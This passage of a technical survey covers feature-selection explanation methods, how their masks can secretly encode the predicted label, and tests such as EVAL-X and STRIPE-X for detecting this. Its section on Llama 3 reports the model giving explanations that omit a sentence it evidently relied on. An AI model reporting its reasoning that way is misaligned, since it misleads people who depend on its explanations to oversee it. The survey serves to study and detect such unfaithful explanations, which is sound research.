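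The methods that produced these masks have no selector and no second network with which to develop a code. The pattern probably reveals the class without one, for instance because a mask over a ship is shaped like a ship. Some dependence between mask and label is therefore normal even for a good explanation, and it does harm only when the network that scores the explanation can learn to use it. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) likewise argues that ROAR's retrained model exploits a spurious correlation between mask and label.

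Rong and colleagues also showed that this distorts comparisons between methods. They ranked eight explanation methods by erasing pixels in both orders and retraining each time. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when they filled the gaps with a fixed colour. It rose to 0.61 when they used noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels, which made the mask much harder to recover from the picture.

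### REAL-X

In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor only on random masks, like EVAL-X's surrogate. The selector then maximizes the joint objective over its own weights $\beta$ alone, so the predictor's weights $\theta$ no longer change in response to the selector's masks. If the selector starts keeping pixel 300 for sevens, it gains nothing unless that pixel's value is evidence for a 7, because the predictor doesn't adapt. In the tree with three features, REAL-X's ideal selector shows the switch feature whenever the penalty per feature is below 0.116.

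The selector still makes yes-or-no choices, which gradients can't pass through, so REAL-X estimates the gradient with REBAR, which uses a continuous approximation of the choices to reduce the noise of the score-function gradient. Like INVASE, REAL-X can keep a different number of features for each input.

*Don't be fooled* (2023) classifies REAL-X as a class-independent method because its selector takes only the input and returns one mask, whereas FastSHAP returns separate scores for each class. For a picture that could be a 4 or a 9, REAL-X marks the pixels that best predict the label but does not show which pixels support 4 and which support 9.

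### Digits and synthetic data

On handwritten digits, Jethani and colleagues obtained these accuracies under EVAL-X:

| Method | How the predictor was trained | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | jointly with the selector | 11.4 |
| INVASE | jointly with the selector | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | on random masks | 86.7 |

L2X's score is only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, although its own predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from one pixel. Nearly all of that accuracy must have come from the pixel's position. INVASE's selections contain more real evidence, since a network that never learned INVASE's code can classify half of the digits correctly from them.

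The comparison somewhat favours REAL-X because its selector is trained using a predictor that learned from random masks, and EVAL-X scores the selections with another network trained the same way. A high score shows that REAL-X met its training objective and that its selections work without a private code between selector and predictor. Independent evidence that it selects the right features has to come from data where the researchers already know which features are right.

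Jethani and colleagues therefore used synthetic data with eleven features, one of which is a switch. In one dataset of this type, which Ellinson and colleagues also use, every feature is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and the label is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^U)$, where

$$U = \begin{cases} x_1 x_2 & \text{if } x_{11} < 0 \\ x_3^2 + x_4^2 + x_5^2 + x_6^2 - 4 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

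The correct selection is features 1, 2 and 11 for half of the inputs and features 3 to 6 and 11 for the other half. A faithful selector would therefore select feature 11 for every input, while one that encodes perfectly would never select it, because its mask already shows which formula applies.

Averages over all the features can hide this failure. The encoding selector finds two of three relevant features in one half of the data and four of five in the other, or 73% on average, which might look decent. Jethani and colleagues therefore measured separately how often each method selected the switch feature. REAL-X selected it more often than the jointly trained methods.

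### Chest X-rays

The research on encoding began partly with a medical problem, detecting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). An earlier workshop paper, *Can We Learn to Explain Chest X-Rays?*, tested selectors on this task and found that they encoded predictions in their selections while omitting the important features. Encoding is especially easy when a task has only two possible answers. The selector could show any patch for an enlarged heart and nothing for a healthy one.

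For the 2021 paper, two radiologists ranked the explanations that different methods produced for 50 X-rays, with 1 as the best rank. REAL-X had a mean rank of 1.08 and L2X had 3.57. A mean of 1.08 implies that REAL-X came first in at least about 92% of the rankings.

The radiologists judged how plausible the masks were, and a plausible mask can still misrepresent a classifier. But REAL-X learns from labels and shows which parts of an X-ray predict cardiomegaly, which radiologists know something about. They would correctly reject a patch in an empty corner that served only to signal the diagnosis. They might also reject a faithful mask if the dataset contained a misleading cue, such as a marking that one hospital adds to the X-rays of its heart patients. Fifty images and two raters are enough to establish a difference as large as the one between REAL-X and L2X, but they are little evidence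 of how REAL-X would do on other diseases or against methods that don't encode the answer in the mask.

### A predictor for every subset

Both EVAL-X and REAL-X depend on a network that predicts well from any subset of features. Ellinson and colleagues name this requirement as one of two challenges of training REAL-X's predictor separately; the other is that gradients can't pass through the whole model. Predicting well from every subset is difficult because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets, so each comes up about once in 2,048 random draws. Even a small digit image, at 28 by 28 pixels, has about $10^{236}$ subsets.

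Random masks also cover these subsets very unevenly. With a fair coin flip for each of 784 pixels, they leave 392 visible on average, and almost always between 350 and 434. A mask with a single visible pixel practically never occurs in training, so L2X's one-pixel masks are far outside the range that EVAL-X's surrogate learned from. This may account for some of the drop to 11.4%. The conclusion about L2X hardly depends on it, since one pixel's value could not explain an accuracy of 96.0%. INVASE's 50.3% is harder to interpret, because it could reflect a partial code, masks of a size that the surrogate handles badly, or both. Jethani and colleagues compared their single network with separate models, one for each of the 2,048 subsets of eleven features. That comparison doesn't settle whether the surrogate handles rare mask sizes well, because with so few features random masks of every size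 are reasonably common.

If REAL-X's predictor does poorly when few pixels are visible, the selector has to show more pixels than the evidence requires. The selector may also learn to exploit the predictor's errors on unusual masks, as a masking network can exploit those of a frozen classifier.

Oosterhuis and colleagues object that the remedy in the 2021 paper appears to improve the situation but "does not address the underlying problem". In REAL-X the predictor can't learn a code from the mask, but the selector still processes the whole input before choosing, so its choice can depend on features it then hides. By their definition, a selector leaks information if its choice of mask depends on anything outside the visible features, even if the predictor ignores the mask's pattern.

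The tree with three features shows how this can happen with an ideal predictor. If the penalty is raised to 0.15 per feature and the input has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, showing $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores −0.625, while showing only $x_2$ scores −0.591. The selector therefore again hides the switch, $x_1$, which determines which of the other features matters. If $x_1$ were 0 instead, the selector would show only $x_3$, for the same reason. The predictor does not account for this rule, so it gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7 when it receives $x_2 = 1$. Someone who knew how the selector chooses could infer that $x_1 = 1$ and that the true probability is 0.9.

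## Tests for encoded answers, 2023 to 2024

Even REAL-X's selector can leave a switch feature out of its mask, and an outside evaluator has only the inputs, masks and labels with which to detect this. EVAL-X often misses such cases. Papers published in 2023 and 2024 explained why and introduced a stricter test that is harder to compute.

### Explanations for a chosen class

*Don't be fooled* calls FastSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME class-dependent because they return separate scores for each class. If a tester supplies the correct label as the class, the top-ranked features can predict that label better than the complete input does. The paper calls this label leakage. This can happen without joint training because the explainer is given the correct label.

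The proof uses an example with two features and two classes. The feature $x_1$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $x_2$ is always 0.5, and the label is 1 with probability $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Because $x_2$ never varies, someone who sees only $x_2$ has to give both labels a probability of 0.5. Take an input with $x_1 = 0.2$, for which the true probability of label 1 is 0.35. The explainer may show one feature, and it picks the one that makes the supplied label look likelier:

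- If the label is 1, it shows $x_2$, and the label's probability appears to be 0.5 instead of 0.35.
- If the label is 0, it shows $x_1$, and the label's probability is 0.65, the same as with both features.

The label always appears at least as likely as it should, and sometimes more likely. The average log-likelihood over all inputs is −0.55 with one feature and −0.65 with both.

Exact Shapley values produce the same explanation. For class 1, revealing $x_1$ lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.35, so $x_1$ has a Shapley value of −0.15 and ranks below $x_2$, which has a value of 0. For class 0, $x_1$ has a value of 0.15 and ranks first. A FastSHAP network that matched these values exactly would therefore leak the label.

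*Don't be fooled* gives the example of a patient who has a 55% chance of returning to hospital and whose discharge summary includes the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

Giving the explainer the classifier's predicted class instead of the correct label removes the advantage on average, because the explanation then depends only on the input, and processing an input cannot add information about the label. Individual explanations can still mislead. For example, the predicted class for a patient with a 55% chance of readmission is also readmission, so the explainer could drop the word "denies" as before.

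Label leakage is also separate from encoding. L2X's selector never receives the label, so it can't leak the label in this sense, but it can still encode its own prediction in the position of a pixel it selects.

### Scoring the whole label distribution

The remedy in *Don't be fooled* is to value a set of features by how well it preserves the probabilities of all classes at once. With $q$ for the surrogate model, the value of a set $S$ is

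$$v_x(S) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x_S)\big)$$

The value is 0 when the visible features give the same prediction as the complete input, and negative otherwise. In the two-feature example with $x_1 = 0.2$, the complete input gives probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Hiding $x_1$ changes both to 0.5, a divergence of 0.046. The Shapley values are 0.046 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, whichever label is correct.

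SHAP-KL computes these Shapley values for one input at a time, as KernelSHAP does. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to predict them in one pass, using FastSHAP's loss with the new $v$. The paper classes both methods, along with REAL-X, as distribution-aware.

The drawback, as with REAL-X's masks, is that the scores don't show which class a feature supports. The paper still recommends class-dependent scores when the question concerns the same class for every input, for example when a chemist wants to know which parts of molecules stop a bacterium from growing.

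### Results on clinical data

The experiments tested seven class-dependent methods and three distribution-aware ones. The tasks were to detect a heart conduction fault in ECGs, grade diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and predict from discharge summaries whether a patient would return within 30 days. Each method's score is the average height of its inclusion curve, which plots the log-likelihood a surrogate model assigned to the correct label.

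When the explainers received the correct label, many of the class-dependent methods scored higher on part of the input than on all of it, in all three datasets. This could be leakage, or the surrogate could be worse at handling complete inputs. The researchers used SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL to separate the two explanations. These methods can't leak on average, so any score above that of the complete input must come from the surrogate's errors. FastSHAP-KL slightly exceeded the complete input's score on the retinal photographs, and SHAP-KL did the same on the discharge summaries, but both exceeded it by less than the class-dependent methods did. Leakage is therefore more likely to be the main cause, provided the surrogate's errors are about as large for both kinds of method.

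In the table, the class-dependent methods received the classifier's predicted class instead. Higher scores are better, and SHAP-S is KernelSHAP run on a surrogate.

| Method | Type | ECGs | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | class-dependent | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
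| SHAP-S | class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| REAL-X | distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | training failed |
| Grad-CAM | class-dependent | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |

FastSHAP-KL does much better than FastSHAP on the retinal photographs and a little better on the ECGs. On the discharge summaries FastSHAP does slightly better, though the confidence intervals overlap. The paper proves that the best possible method for this score is distribution-aware, but none of the methods it tested optimizes the score directly. The retinal results also show that the score is only loosely related to the accuracy of Shapley values, since FastSHAP-KL beats SHAP-KL by a wide margin even though both estimate the same quantities.

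Sometimes no single ranking is best for every number of visible features. Suppose $x_3$ alone almost determines the label, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine it exactly together but reveal little separately. The best single feature is then $x_3$ and the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$, but a ranking that starts with $x_3$ can't have that pair as its top two.

### Fooling EVAL-X with film reviews

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) set out to build encoded explanations that would pass EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues had suggested detecting encoding by looking for a sharp drop from a system's own accuracy to its accuracy under EVAL-X. Hsia and colleagues chose to count a drop of more than 10% as sharp and called this boundary the encoding cutoff. Their film-review classifier was 92.5% accurate, so the cutoff was about 83%.

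Their first method selects words that are typical of the classifier's predicted label. For every token, it divides the token's frequency in training reviews with that label by its frequency in the other reviews. It then shows the $k$ tokens in the review with the highest ratios. Accuracy under EVAL-X was 61.5% with one token and 77.6% with five, both clearly below the cutoff, and 89.4% with 20 tokens, well above it. With ten tokens it was 83.7%, just above the cutoff, but retraining the surrogate from different random seeds moved this figure by about 5 points, so some of the surrogates would have put it below the cutoff.

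The result only partly counts against EVAL-X, because typical words do predict the label. A review that contains "superb" is probably positive, and EVAL-X correctly gives credit for that. But the selection is a poor explanation of the classifier, since any other classifier that predicted the same label would get the same words. For a mixed review that the classifier labels positive, the method also shows only the praise, and EVAL-X cannot detect that the complaints are missing when the prediction is right.

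The second method exploits the surrogate's mistakes. Someone with access to the surrogate can search a review for a single token, even a meaningless one, that makes it output the desired label. Accuracy under EVAL-X then matches the classifier's own. To do this without access to the surrogate, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it and chose tokens by majority vote. They report that accuracy passes the cutoff with 50 or more tokens, but their detailed results are less regular. A single token also passed, with 84.0% against the system's own 89.0%, while ten tokens failed, with 80.0% against 92.5%.

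Hsia and colleagues also fooled two tests that run the original classifier. Comprehensiveness measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when the selected words are removed, and sufficiency measures how much of it remains when only those words are kept. They added a detector that recognizes partly deleted reviews and then outputs whatever confidence gives the best score. The system's accuracy on complete reviews stayed the same. The combined score for randomly chosen words rose from −0.05 to 0.77, compared with 0.37 for LIME on the unaltered classifier. This method requires control over the classifier, whereas fooling EVAL-X requires control over only the explanations.

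### A definition of encoding

Without an exact definition, nobody could settle whether the typical words in a film review count as encoding. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply one. For a mask $s$, let $E_s$ be 1 if the selector chooses $s$ for an input and 0 if it chooses any other mask. An explanation is encoding if, for some masks and values that it produces with positive probability,

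$$Y \not\perp E_s \mid X_s = a$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The condition is that someone who already knows the values $a$ of the features in $s$ still learns something about the label from whether the selector chose $s$. For selections that occur, this is equivalent to the equation of Oosterhuis and colleagues. When the test is applied to an explanation of a classifier rather than of the data, $Y$ is the classifier's output.

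The simplest one-pixel digit code reserves one pixel for each digit. Suppose pixel 300 stands for 7 and is a background pixel that is always black. About 10% of all pictures are sevens, and knowing that pixel 300 is black doesn't change that probability. But the selector keeps pixel 300 for every seven and for no other digit. The label therefore depends on $E_s$ even when the pixel's value is known, so the explanation is encoding.

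Puli and colleagues prove that a selector encodes only if two conditions hold. The visible values must leave it uncertain whether the selector would choose this mask, and the choice of mask must carry information about the label beyond what those values provide. A selector that always shows the same features fails the first condition, and one that picks between two features by a coin flip unrelated to the label fails the second, so neither encodes. A selector can avoid encoding and still be poor, for example by always showing a blank corner. The absence of encoding guarantees only that the visible values account for all of the explanation's predictive power.

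The definition also covers hidden switch features and a subtler case, which Puli and colleagues illustrate with reviews that describe both a film and the writer's day. Suppose a review calls the film "not great" and the day "terrible". "Terrible" is the stronger sign of a negative review, so a selector might show that word because "not great" indicates that the review is negative. The typical words that Hsia and colleagues choose can encode the answer in this way whenever the prediction depends on words that the selection leaves out.

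Encoding can occur without a selector. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention model that predicts as well as possible. Its highest attention weights fall on the feature that a switch makes relevant and never on the switch itself, so using those weights to explain the prediction would give an encoding explanation.

### How the older tests rank a hidden switch

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a test of encoding. A weak detector never gives its best possible score to an encoding explanation, while a strong detector scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

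Their counterexample has the same structure as the earlier tree with three features and the switch $x_1$. The encoding selector shows $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$, and never shows $x_1$.

When $x_1 = 1$, ROAR erases $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ and $x_3$. The switch alone doesn't predict the label, and $x_3$ is irrelevant on this branch. The same holds on the other branch, so the retrained classifier does no better than chance, and ROAR gives the encoding selector its best possible score. ROAR is therefore not even a weak detector. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* had identified a related flaw in 2023 by proving that an attribution with less information about the model can get a better ROAR score. Puli and colleagues extend their own proof about ROAR to FRESH, a text method that, as they describe it, also deletes the selected words and tests prediction from the rest.

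EVAL-X with log-likelihood is a weak detector of encoding. A selector can reach the best score only if the values it shows give the same prediction as the complete input, in which case the choice of mask adds no information and the selector is not encoding. This guarantee fails when a limit on the number of features puts that score out of reach. With a limit of one feature, the encoding selector scores −0.44, the highest score possible. A selector that always shows the switch does not encode, but it scores only −0.69.

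The guarantee also does not hold when EVAL-X uses accuracy instead of log-likelihood. Hiding the switch in the tree lowers the surrogate's probability for the more likely label from 0.9 to 0.7, but the predicted label stays the same, so explanations with and without the switch are both 90% accurate. A measure based on ranking has the same weakness, and Hsia and colleagues fooled EVAL-X on both measures. Accuracy does detect crude codes such as L2X's single pixels.

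### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues turn the definition into a penalty. For each explanation, they take the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the visible values, and average it over the data:

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)} \, I(E_s; Y \mid X_s = a)$$

They prove that $\phi$ is zero exactly when the explanation is not encoding. Their test, STRIPE-X, subtracts it from the EVAL-X score with a weight $\alpha$:

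$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \, \phi$$

For the tree with three features, the exact scores with $\alpha = 20$ are:

| What the selector shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | $\phi$ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The switch and the relevant feature | no | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Only the relevant feature | yes | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always $x_2$ | no | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Always the switch | no | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

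A predictor given no input values scores −0.693, the value in the last row, by assigning both labels a probability of 0.5. Visible values can't lower an ideal predictor's average score below this unless the selection is encoding, so every non-encoding explanation scores at least −0.693. A large enough $\alpha$ pushes a given encoding explanation below that score, and in the tree any $\alpha$ above 3.6 guarantees this. The score threshold is lower with more classes, for example −2.30 for ten equally common digits.

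An explanation of unknown origin encodes the answer if its STRIPE-X score is below the threshold and the estimates are accurate.

STRIPE-X is harder to defend as a ranking because it places a mask that always shows pure noise above one that reveals nearly all the evidence but omits a switch. Many users would prefer the second mask. It makes more sense to use STRIPE-X to reject encoding explanations and EVAL-X to rank those that remain.

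### What must be estimated

These probabilities aren't known exactly for real data, so two networks estimate them. The first is EVAL-X's surrogate. The second predicts whether the selector would choose a given mask, and takes as input the visible values and either the label or a blank marker in its place. If including the label improves the prediction, the choice of mask and the label are related, and the size of the improvement gives $\phi$.

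Puli and colleagues tested this on pictures made of four patches. The left patches have a colour, and the right patches each show a cat or a dog. If the colour is blue, the upper animal determines the label, and if it is red, the lower one does. In the table, higher scores are better and the threshold for STRIPE-X is −0.69.

| What the mask shows | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
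| Colour and the relevant animal | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the relevant animal | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the full prediction | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| One of two colour patches, chosen by the predicted label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

STRIPE-X puts all three encoding masks below the threshold, while ROAR gives two of them its top score. Puli and colleagues also trained REAL-X to select a single patch. Its masks showed only the relevant animal for every picture in the dataset, so REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues had designed to prevent encoding, does encode when limited to one patch.

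The margins depend on a rough estimate of $\phi$. For the mask that shows only the relevant animal, the penalty of 0.46 implies a $\phi$ of 0.023. If every patch clearly shows whether the animal is a dog, the exact value is 0.22, about ten times the estimate. With $\alpha = 10$, the score would have been −0.64 and the mask would have passed. Puli and colleagues chose $\alpha = 20$ because it separated masks they already knew were encoding from masks they knew were not. A tester with unfamiliar data would not have such known masks for choosing $\alpha$.

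Errors in the surrogate can do more damage. Puli and colleagues describe a surrogate that wrongly gives label 1 a probability of 1 whenever it receives one noise feature, and does the same for label 0 with another. A selector that reveals the right one of these features for each input gets the best possible EVAL-X score by selecting only noise. They also cite the retinal photographs in *Don't be fooled* as a case where estimation errors made part of the input score better than all of it.

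### Explanations written by a language model

Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to test explanations from Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model. They generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective for the writer's day and one for a film. A second sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. The researchers asked the model for the sentiment about the film and the words it based its answer on.

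Llama 3's explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.50, above the threshold of −0.69, which gives no sign of encoding. But $\phi$ was 0.114, and the STRIPE-X score was −2.78. In more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 picked the adjective that applied to the film and left out the second sentence, so a reader of the explanations would conclude that only the adjectives mattered. Llama 3 had evidently used the second sentence, though, because the adjective it picked changed when that sentence did.

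The paper emphasizes that the prompt told Llama 3 to include every word it had looked at. But the prompt also asked for "as few words as possible", which would tend to make a model drop the second sentence. The experiment shows that STRIPE-X can detect such omissions, but it used a single prompt and artificial reviews, so it is weak evidence of how often language models make them.

### Many masks and a diluted penalty

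The experiments with STRIPE-X used very few distinct masks. The pictures had four patches, and for Llama 3 the researchers kept only the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of the 10,000 reviews. A selector that keeps 20 of 196 patches can choose from about $10^{27}$ masks, so almost every mask in a dataset would occur only once. A network would then have almost no examples from which to learn which inputs lead the selector to choose a particular mask.

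Even with exact probabilities, a code spread over many masks gets a much smaller penalty. With one background pixel per digit, learning whether the selector kept pixel 300 reveals whether the digit is a 7, so $\phi$ is 0.325 and the penalty is 6.5 at $\alpha = 20$. If the selector instead reserves 78 background pixels for each digit and uses them equally often, the predictor can still decode every digit perfectly, but the selector keeps any particular pixel in only one of 780 pictures. Learning that it did not keep pixel 300 then reveals almost nothing, so $\phi$ falls to 0.003 and the penalty to 0.06. The score is −2.36, barely below the threshold of −2.30, and slightly more informative pixels would raise it above the threshold. This example does not contradict the theorem of Puli and colleagues, who prove only that for each pair of explanations, some $\alpha$ is large enough, but no fixed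 $\alpha$ works for all codes.

The definition also applies only to masks that either show or hide each feature. Importance scores must first be converted to such masks, so an answer encoded in their exact values would go unnoticed. Jethani and colleagues warned in 2021 of a similar risk for networks that output the coefficients of a separate linear model for each input, since the coefficients can encode the label.

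The tests take a moderate amount of computing when there are few masks. EVAL-X needs one surrogate for all explainers, while ROAR retrains a classifier for each explainer and usually for several amounts of erased pixels. STRIPE-X needs EVAL-X's surrogate plus another network for each explainer. On one A100 graphics card, training and testing took 20 minutes for the pictures of cats and dogs and under two hours for the reviews, including the time Llama 3 took to write its explanations. Puli and colleagues also describe a version without the extra network, which uses a generative model to fill in the hidden features in many plausible ways for each label, runs the selector on the results, and counts how often it chooses the same mask. A one-pass selector needs little computing for these repeated runs, but the generative model has to produce realistic inputs, and with $10^{27}$ possible masks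 the selector would hardly ever choose the same one twice.

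## Attempts to stop the mask from carrying the answer, 2022 to 2026

A mask can carry the answer only if the predictor can detect which features the selector hid and learn to associate each pattern of hidden features with an answer. REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning these associations by training it on random masks. Since 2022, other researchers have changed the predictor's training in different ways, or have replaced hidden features with realistic values to conceal the pattern. Oosterhuis and colleagues instead limit the information available to the selector.

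### Filling the gaps with plausible values

When people leave a survey question blank, statisticians often fill the gap several times with different plausible answers and average the results, which they call multiple imputation. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, treat hidden features the same way. Their model, LEX, works in three steps:

1. The selector draws a mask $s$.
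2. An imputation model draws values for the hidden features that are plausible given the visible ones.
3. The predictor receives the completed input $\tilde x$ and outputs label probabilities.

Training maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels, averaged over masks and fills:

$$\max_{\beta,\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \log \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_\beta(s \mid x)} \, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim p(\tilde x \mid x,s)} \, q_\theta(y \mid \tilde x) \; - \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{s} R(s) \Big]$$

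In the three-feature tree, $x_1$ determines whether $x_2$ or $x_3$ matters. If only $x_2 = 1$ is visible, half of the fills set $x_1$ to 1 and half set it to 0, so an accurate predictor's probabilities for label 1 average 0.7, which is the probability of label 1 given $x_2 = 1$ alone. A surrogate model would have to learn this average separately for every subset of features. LEX computes it with a predictor that receives only complete inputs, so it can also explain an existing classifier without a surrogate.

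Filling the gaps also hides which pixels the selector kept. If it keeps only pixel 300 of a handwritten 7, the predictor receives a complete digit, often not a 7, in which pixel 300 looks like any other pixel.

L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and the 2016 beer-review model are all special cases of LEX, apart from differences in how they optimize the objective. The main difference Senetaire and colleagues tested was how each method fills in hidden features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X replace every hidden feature with zero.

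On synthetic data with eleven features, five of which mattered for every input, filling hidden features with random draws led to more correct selections than filling them with zeros once the selector kept about five features. This held even when zeros were combined with REAL-X's separately trained predictor. Jethani and colleagues had recommended a marker value that never occurs in the data, but selections became much worse when the constant was outside the range −1 to 1, which contains most of the data. An unusual marker makes it clear which features are hidden, but it seems to make the predictor harder to train.

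In an image test, Senetaire and colleagues placed a handwritten digit and a picture of clothing side by side in random order. The label was the digit, so any pixel the selector kept in the clothing panel was an error. With about 10% of the pixels visible, filling the hidden pixels with realistic values led to fewer such errors than filling them with zeros, whether or not the predictor was trained separately. Senetaire and colleagues interpret these errors as a sign that the predictor uses the mask, but that can't explain the errors of the REAL-X version, whose predictor learned only from random masks. Those more likely come from poor predictions on sparse inputs. The test would also miss a selector that encoded the answer in its choice of pixels within the digit panel.

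The advantage disappeared on photographs of faces, where the task was to detect a smile and the correct region was a box around the mouth. Two kinds of random fill did about as well as a constant in both accuracy and choice of pixels. One of them came from a generative model built to complete partial images, so crude fills probably don't fully explain this.

### A round mask for a given classifier

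Pruning makes a neural network smaller by removing some of its channels. Ganjdanesh, Gao and Huang wanted a pruned classifier to rely on the same parts of an image as the original (*Interpretations Steered Network Pruning via Amortized Inferred Saliency Maps*, 2022). They needed an explainer fast enough to run throughout pruning, so they adapted REAL-X.

REAL-X normally identifies which features predict the label. Ganjdanesh and colleagues replaced the label with the classifier's output probabilities in both stages of training. The predictor takes a masked image and learns to reproduce the classifier's output on the complete image, as FastSHAP's surrogate does. The selector then learns to produce a small mask that keeps the predictor's output as close as possible to the classifier's original output. If the classifier mistakes a sheep for a cow, the mask should therefore show the evidence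 for "cow".

They also restricted the shape of the mask. When they ran REAL-X on small photographs, it chose each pixel separately and often returned scattered dots. Their selector outputs only three numbers, the coordinates $a$ and $b$ of a centre and a width $\sigma$. The probability of keeping the pixel at position $(i,j)$ is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(i-a)^2 + (j-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

When the mask's width is 40 pixels, the program keeps a pixel 40 pixels from the centre with 61% probability and one 80 pixels away with 14% probability. Training the predictor on random masks of the same shape reduces a weakness of REAL-X, whose random masks almost always keep about half the pixels. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, about 9% of the random masks have a width below 40 pixels, so training includes some small regions.

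A round mask described by only three numbers can still encode the answer, since the selector could reserve a different centre for each class. Training the predictor separately, as in REAL-X, is what protects against this. The round shape makes the masks tidier but rules out many correct explanations. A round mask can't mark two separate seals without including the water between them. If a classifier recognizes polar bears by the surrounding snow, a round mask large enough to include the snow will usually include the bear too.

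The evidence for this explainer comes mostly from pruning. On ImageNet, Ganjdanesh and colleagues removed 56.6% of a ResNet-50's computation and lost 0.16 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 0.49 points for the best competing method at a similar size. In a smaller experiment, keeping the three numbers stable worked better than pruning for accuracy alone. But the selector takes the classifier's internal features as input, so keeping the numbers stable also keeps those features stable. A network that only located objects might have helped just as much, but they did not test one.

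### How Hide&Seek works

Ellinson and colleagues, whose *Hide&Seek* appeared in 2026, wanted to keep joint training because it is fast, and to remove the code by changing the fill. Their selector outputs a value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for every feature. The predictor receives a blend of the real value $x_i$ and a random value $\hat x_i$:

$$z_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\hat x_i$$

The program draws $\hat x_i$ from the same feature's other values in the training data. In a table of patients, it might replace one patient's age with another's. The blend changes smoothly with $m_i$, so gradients can pass through it, and training needs neither INVASE's score-function gradient nor REAL-X's approximation. A feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

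The penalty on the mask starts near zero and grows during training. With $d$ features, Ellinson and colleagues minimize

$$-\log q_\theta(y \mid z) + \frac{\lambda_t}{d} \sum_i m_i, \qquad \lambda_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^2 \lambda_{\max}$$

where $t$ counts passes through the training data and $T$ is the total. Halfway through training, the penalty is a quarter of its final value. The networks can therefore learn which features predict the label before the penalty forces them to drop any.

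Averaged over six synthetic datasets, Hide&Seek found 98% of the relevant features when its penalty grew quadratically, 78% when it grew at a constant rate and 38% when it grew fastest at the start. Ellinson and colleagues did not give INVASE or REAL-X a rising penalty or run Hide&Seek with zeros as the fill, so Hide&Seek's overall lead over those methods can't be credited to the random draws alone.

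### Omitting the switch half the time

Ellinson and colleagues prove a bound that is easiest to follow with two equally likely branches. Suppose feature 11 is a switch whose sign decides which other features determine the label. A selector that does not leak shows the switch for every input. A leaking selector hides it whenever it is positive, and the program replaces it with zero. The predictor learns that a zero means "positive", so it predicts as well as before. The leaking pair scores better because it shows one fewer feature on half of the inputs, but the explanations for those inputs omit the switch.

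A leaking pair can omit the switch at least as often as the most common branch occurs. If one branch covers 90% of the inputs, the switch can be missing from 90% of the explanations. With two equally common branches, it can be missing from more than 50%, because the other visible features can also reveal the branch. The result shows that such a pair exists and outperforms the honest one, but not that training will find it.

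Ellinson and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets with such a switch, training each method 20 times per dataset. The run times include training on 10,000 examples and explaining another 10,000.

| Method | Explanations that include the switch | Relevant features found, by dataset | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 97–99% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 88–98% | 76 seconds |
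| L2X | about 58% | 44–53% | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 83–90% | 79 minutes |

INVASE's result is strong evidence that its mask carries a code. Adding the switch wherever INVASE left it out raises the share of relevant features found to at least 99.8% on all three datasets. The switch was therefore almost the only relevant feature INVASE missed, and it was the one feature INVASE could signal through the mask.

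L2X's 58% is harder to interpret because L2X had to choose five of eleven features, and a random choice would include the switch 45% of the time. L2X also missed many ordinary features, so much of its error may come from poor training.

The speed difference between Hide&Seek and REAL-X is also partly due to network size. Hide&Seek used about 3,000 parameters and REAL-X about 57,000, so networks of equal size could give a different speed ratio.

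### Where the guarantee stops

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if inputs with filled-in values have the same distribution as real inputs, because the predictor then can't tell which values were filled in. Their argument requires binary masks and replacement values drawn from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones, and Hide&Seek meets neither condition.

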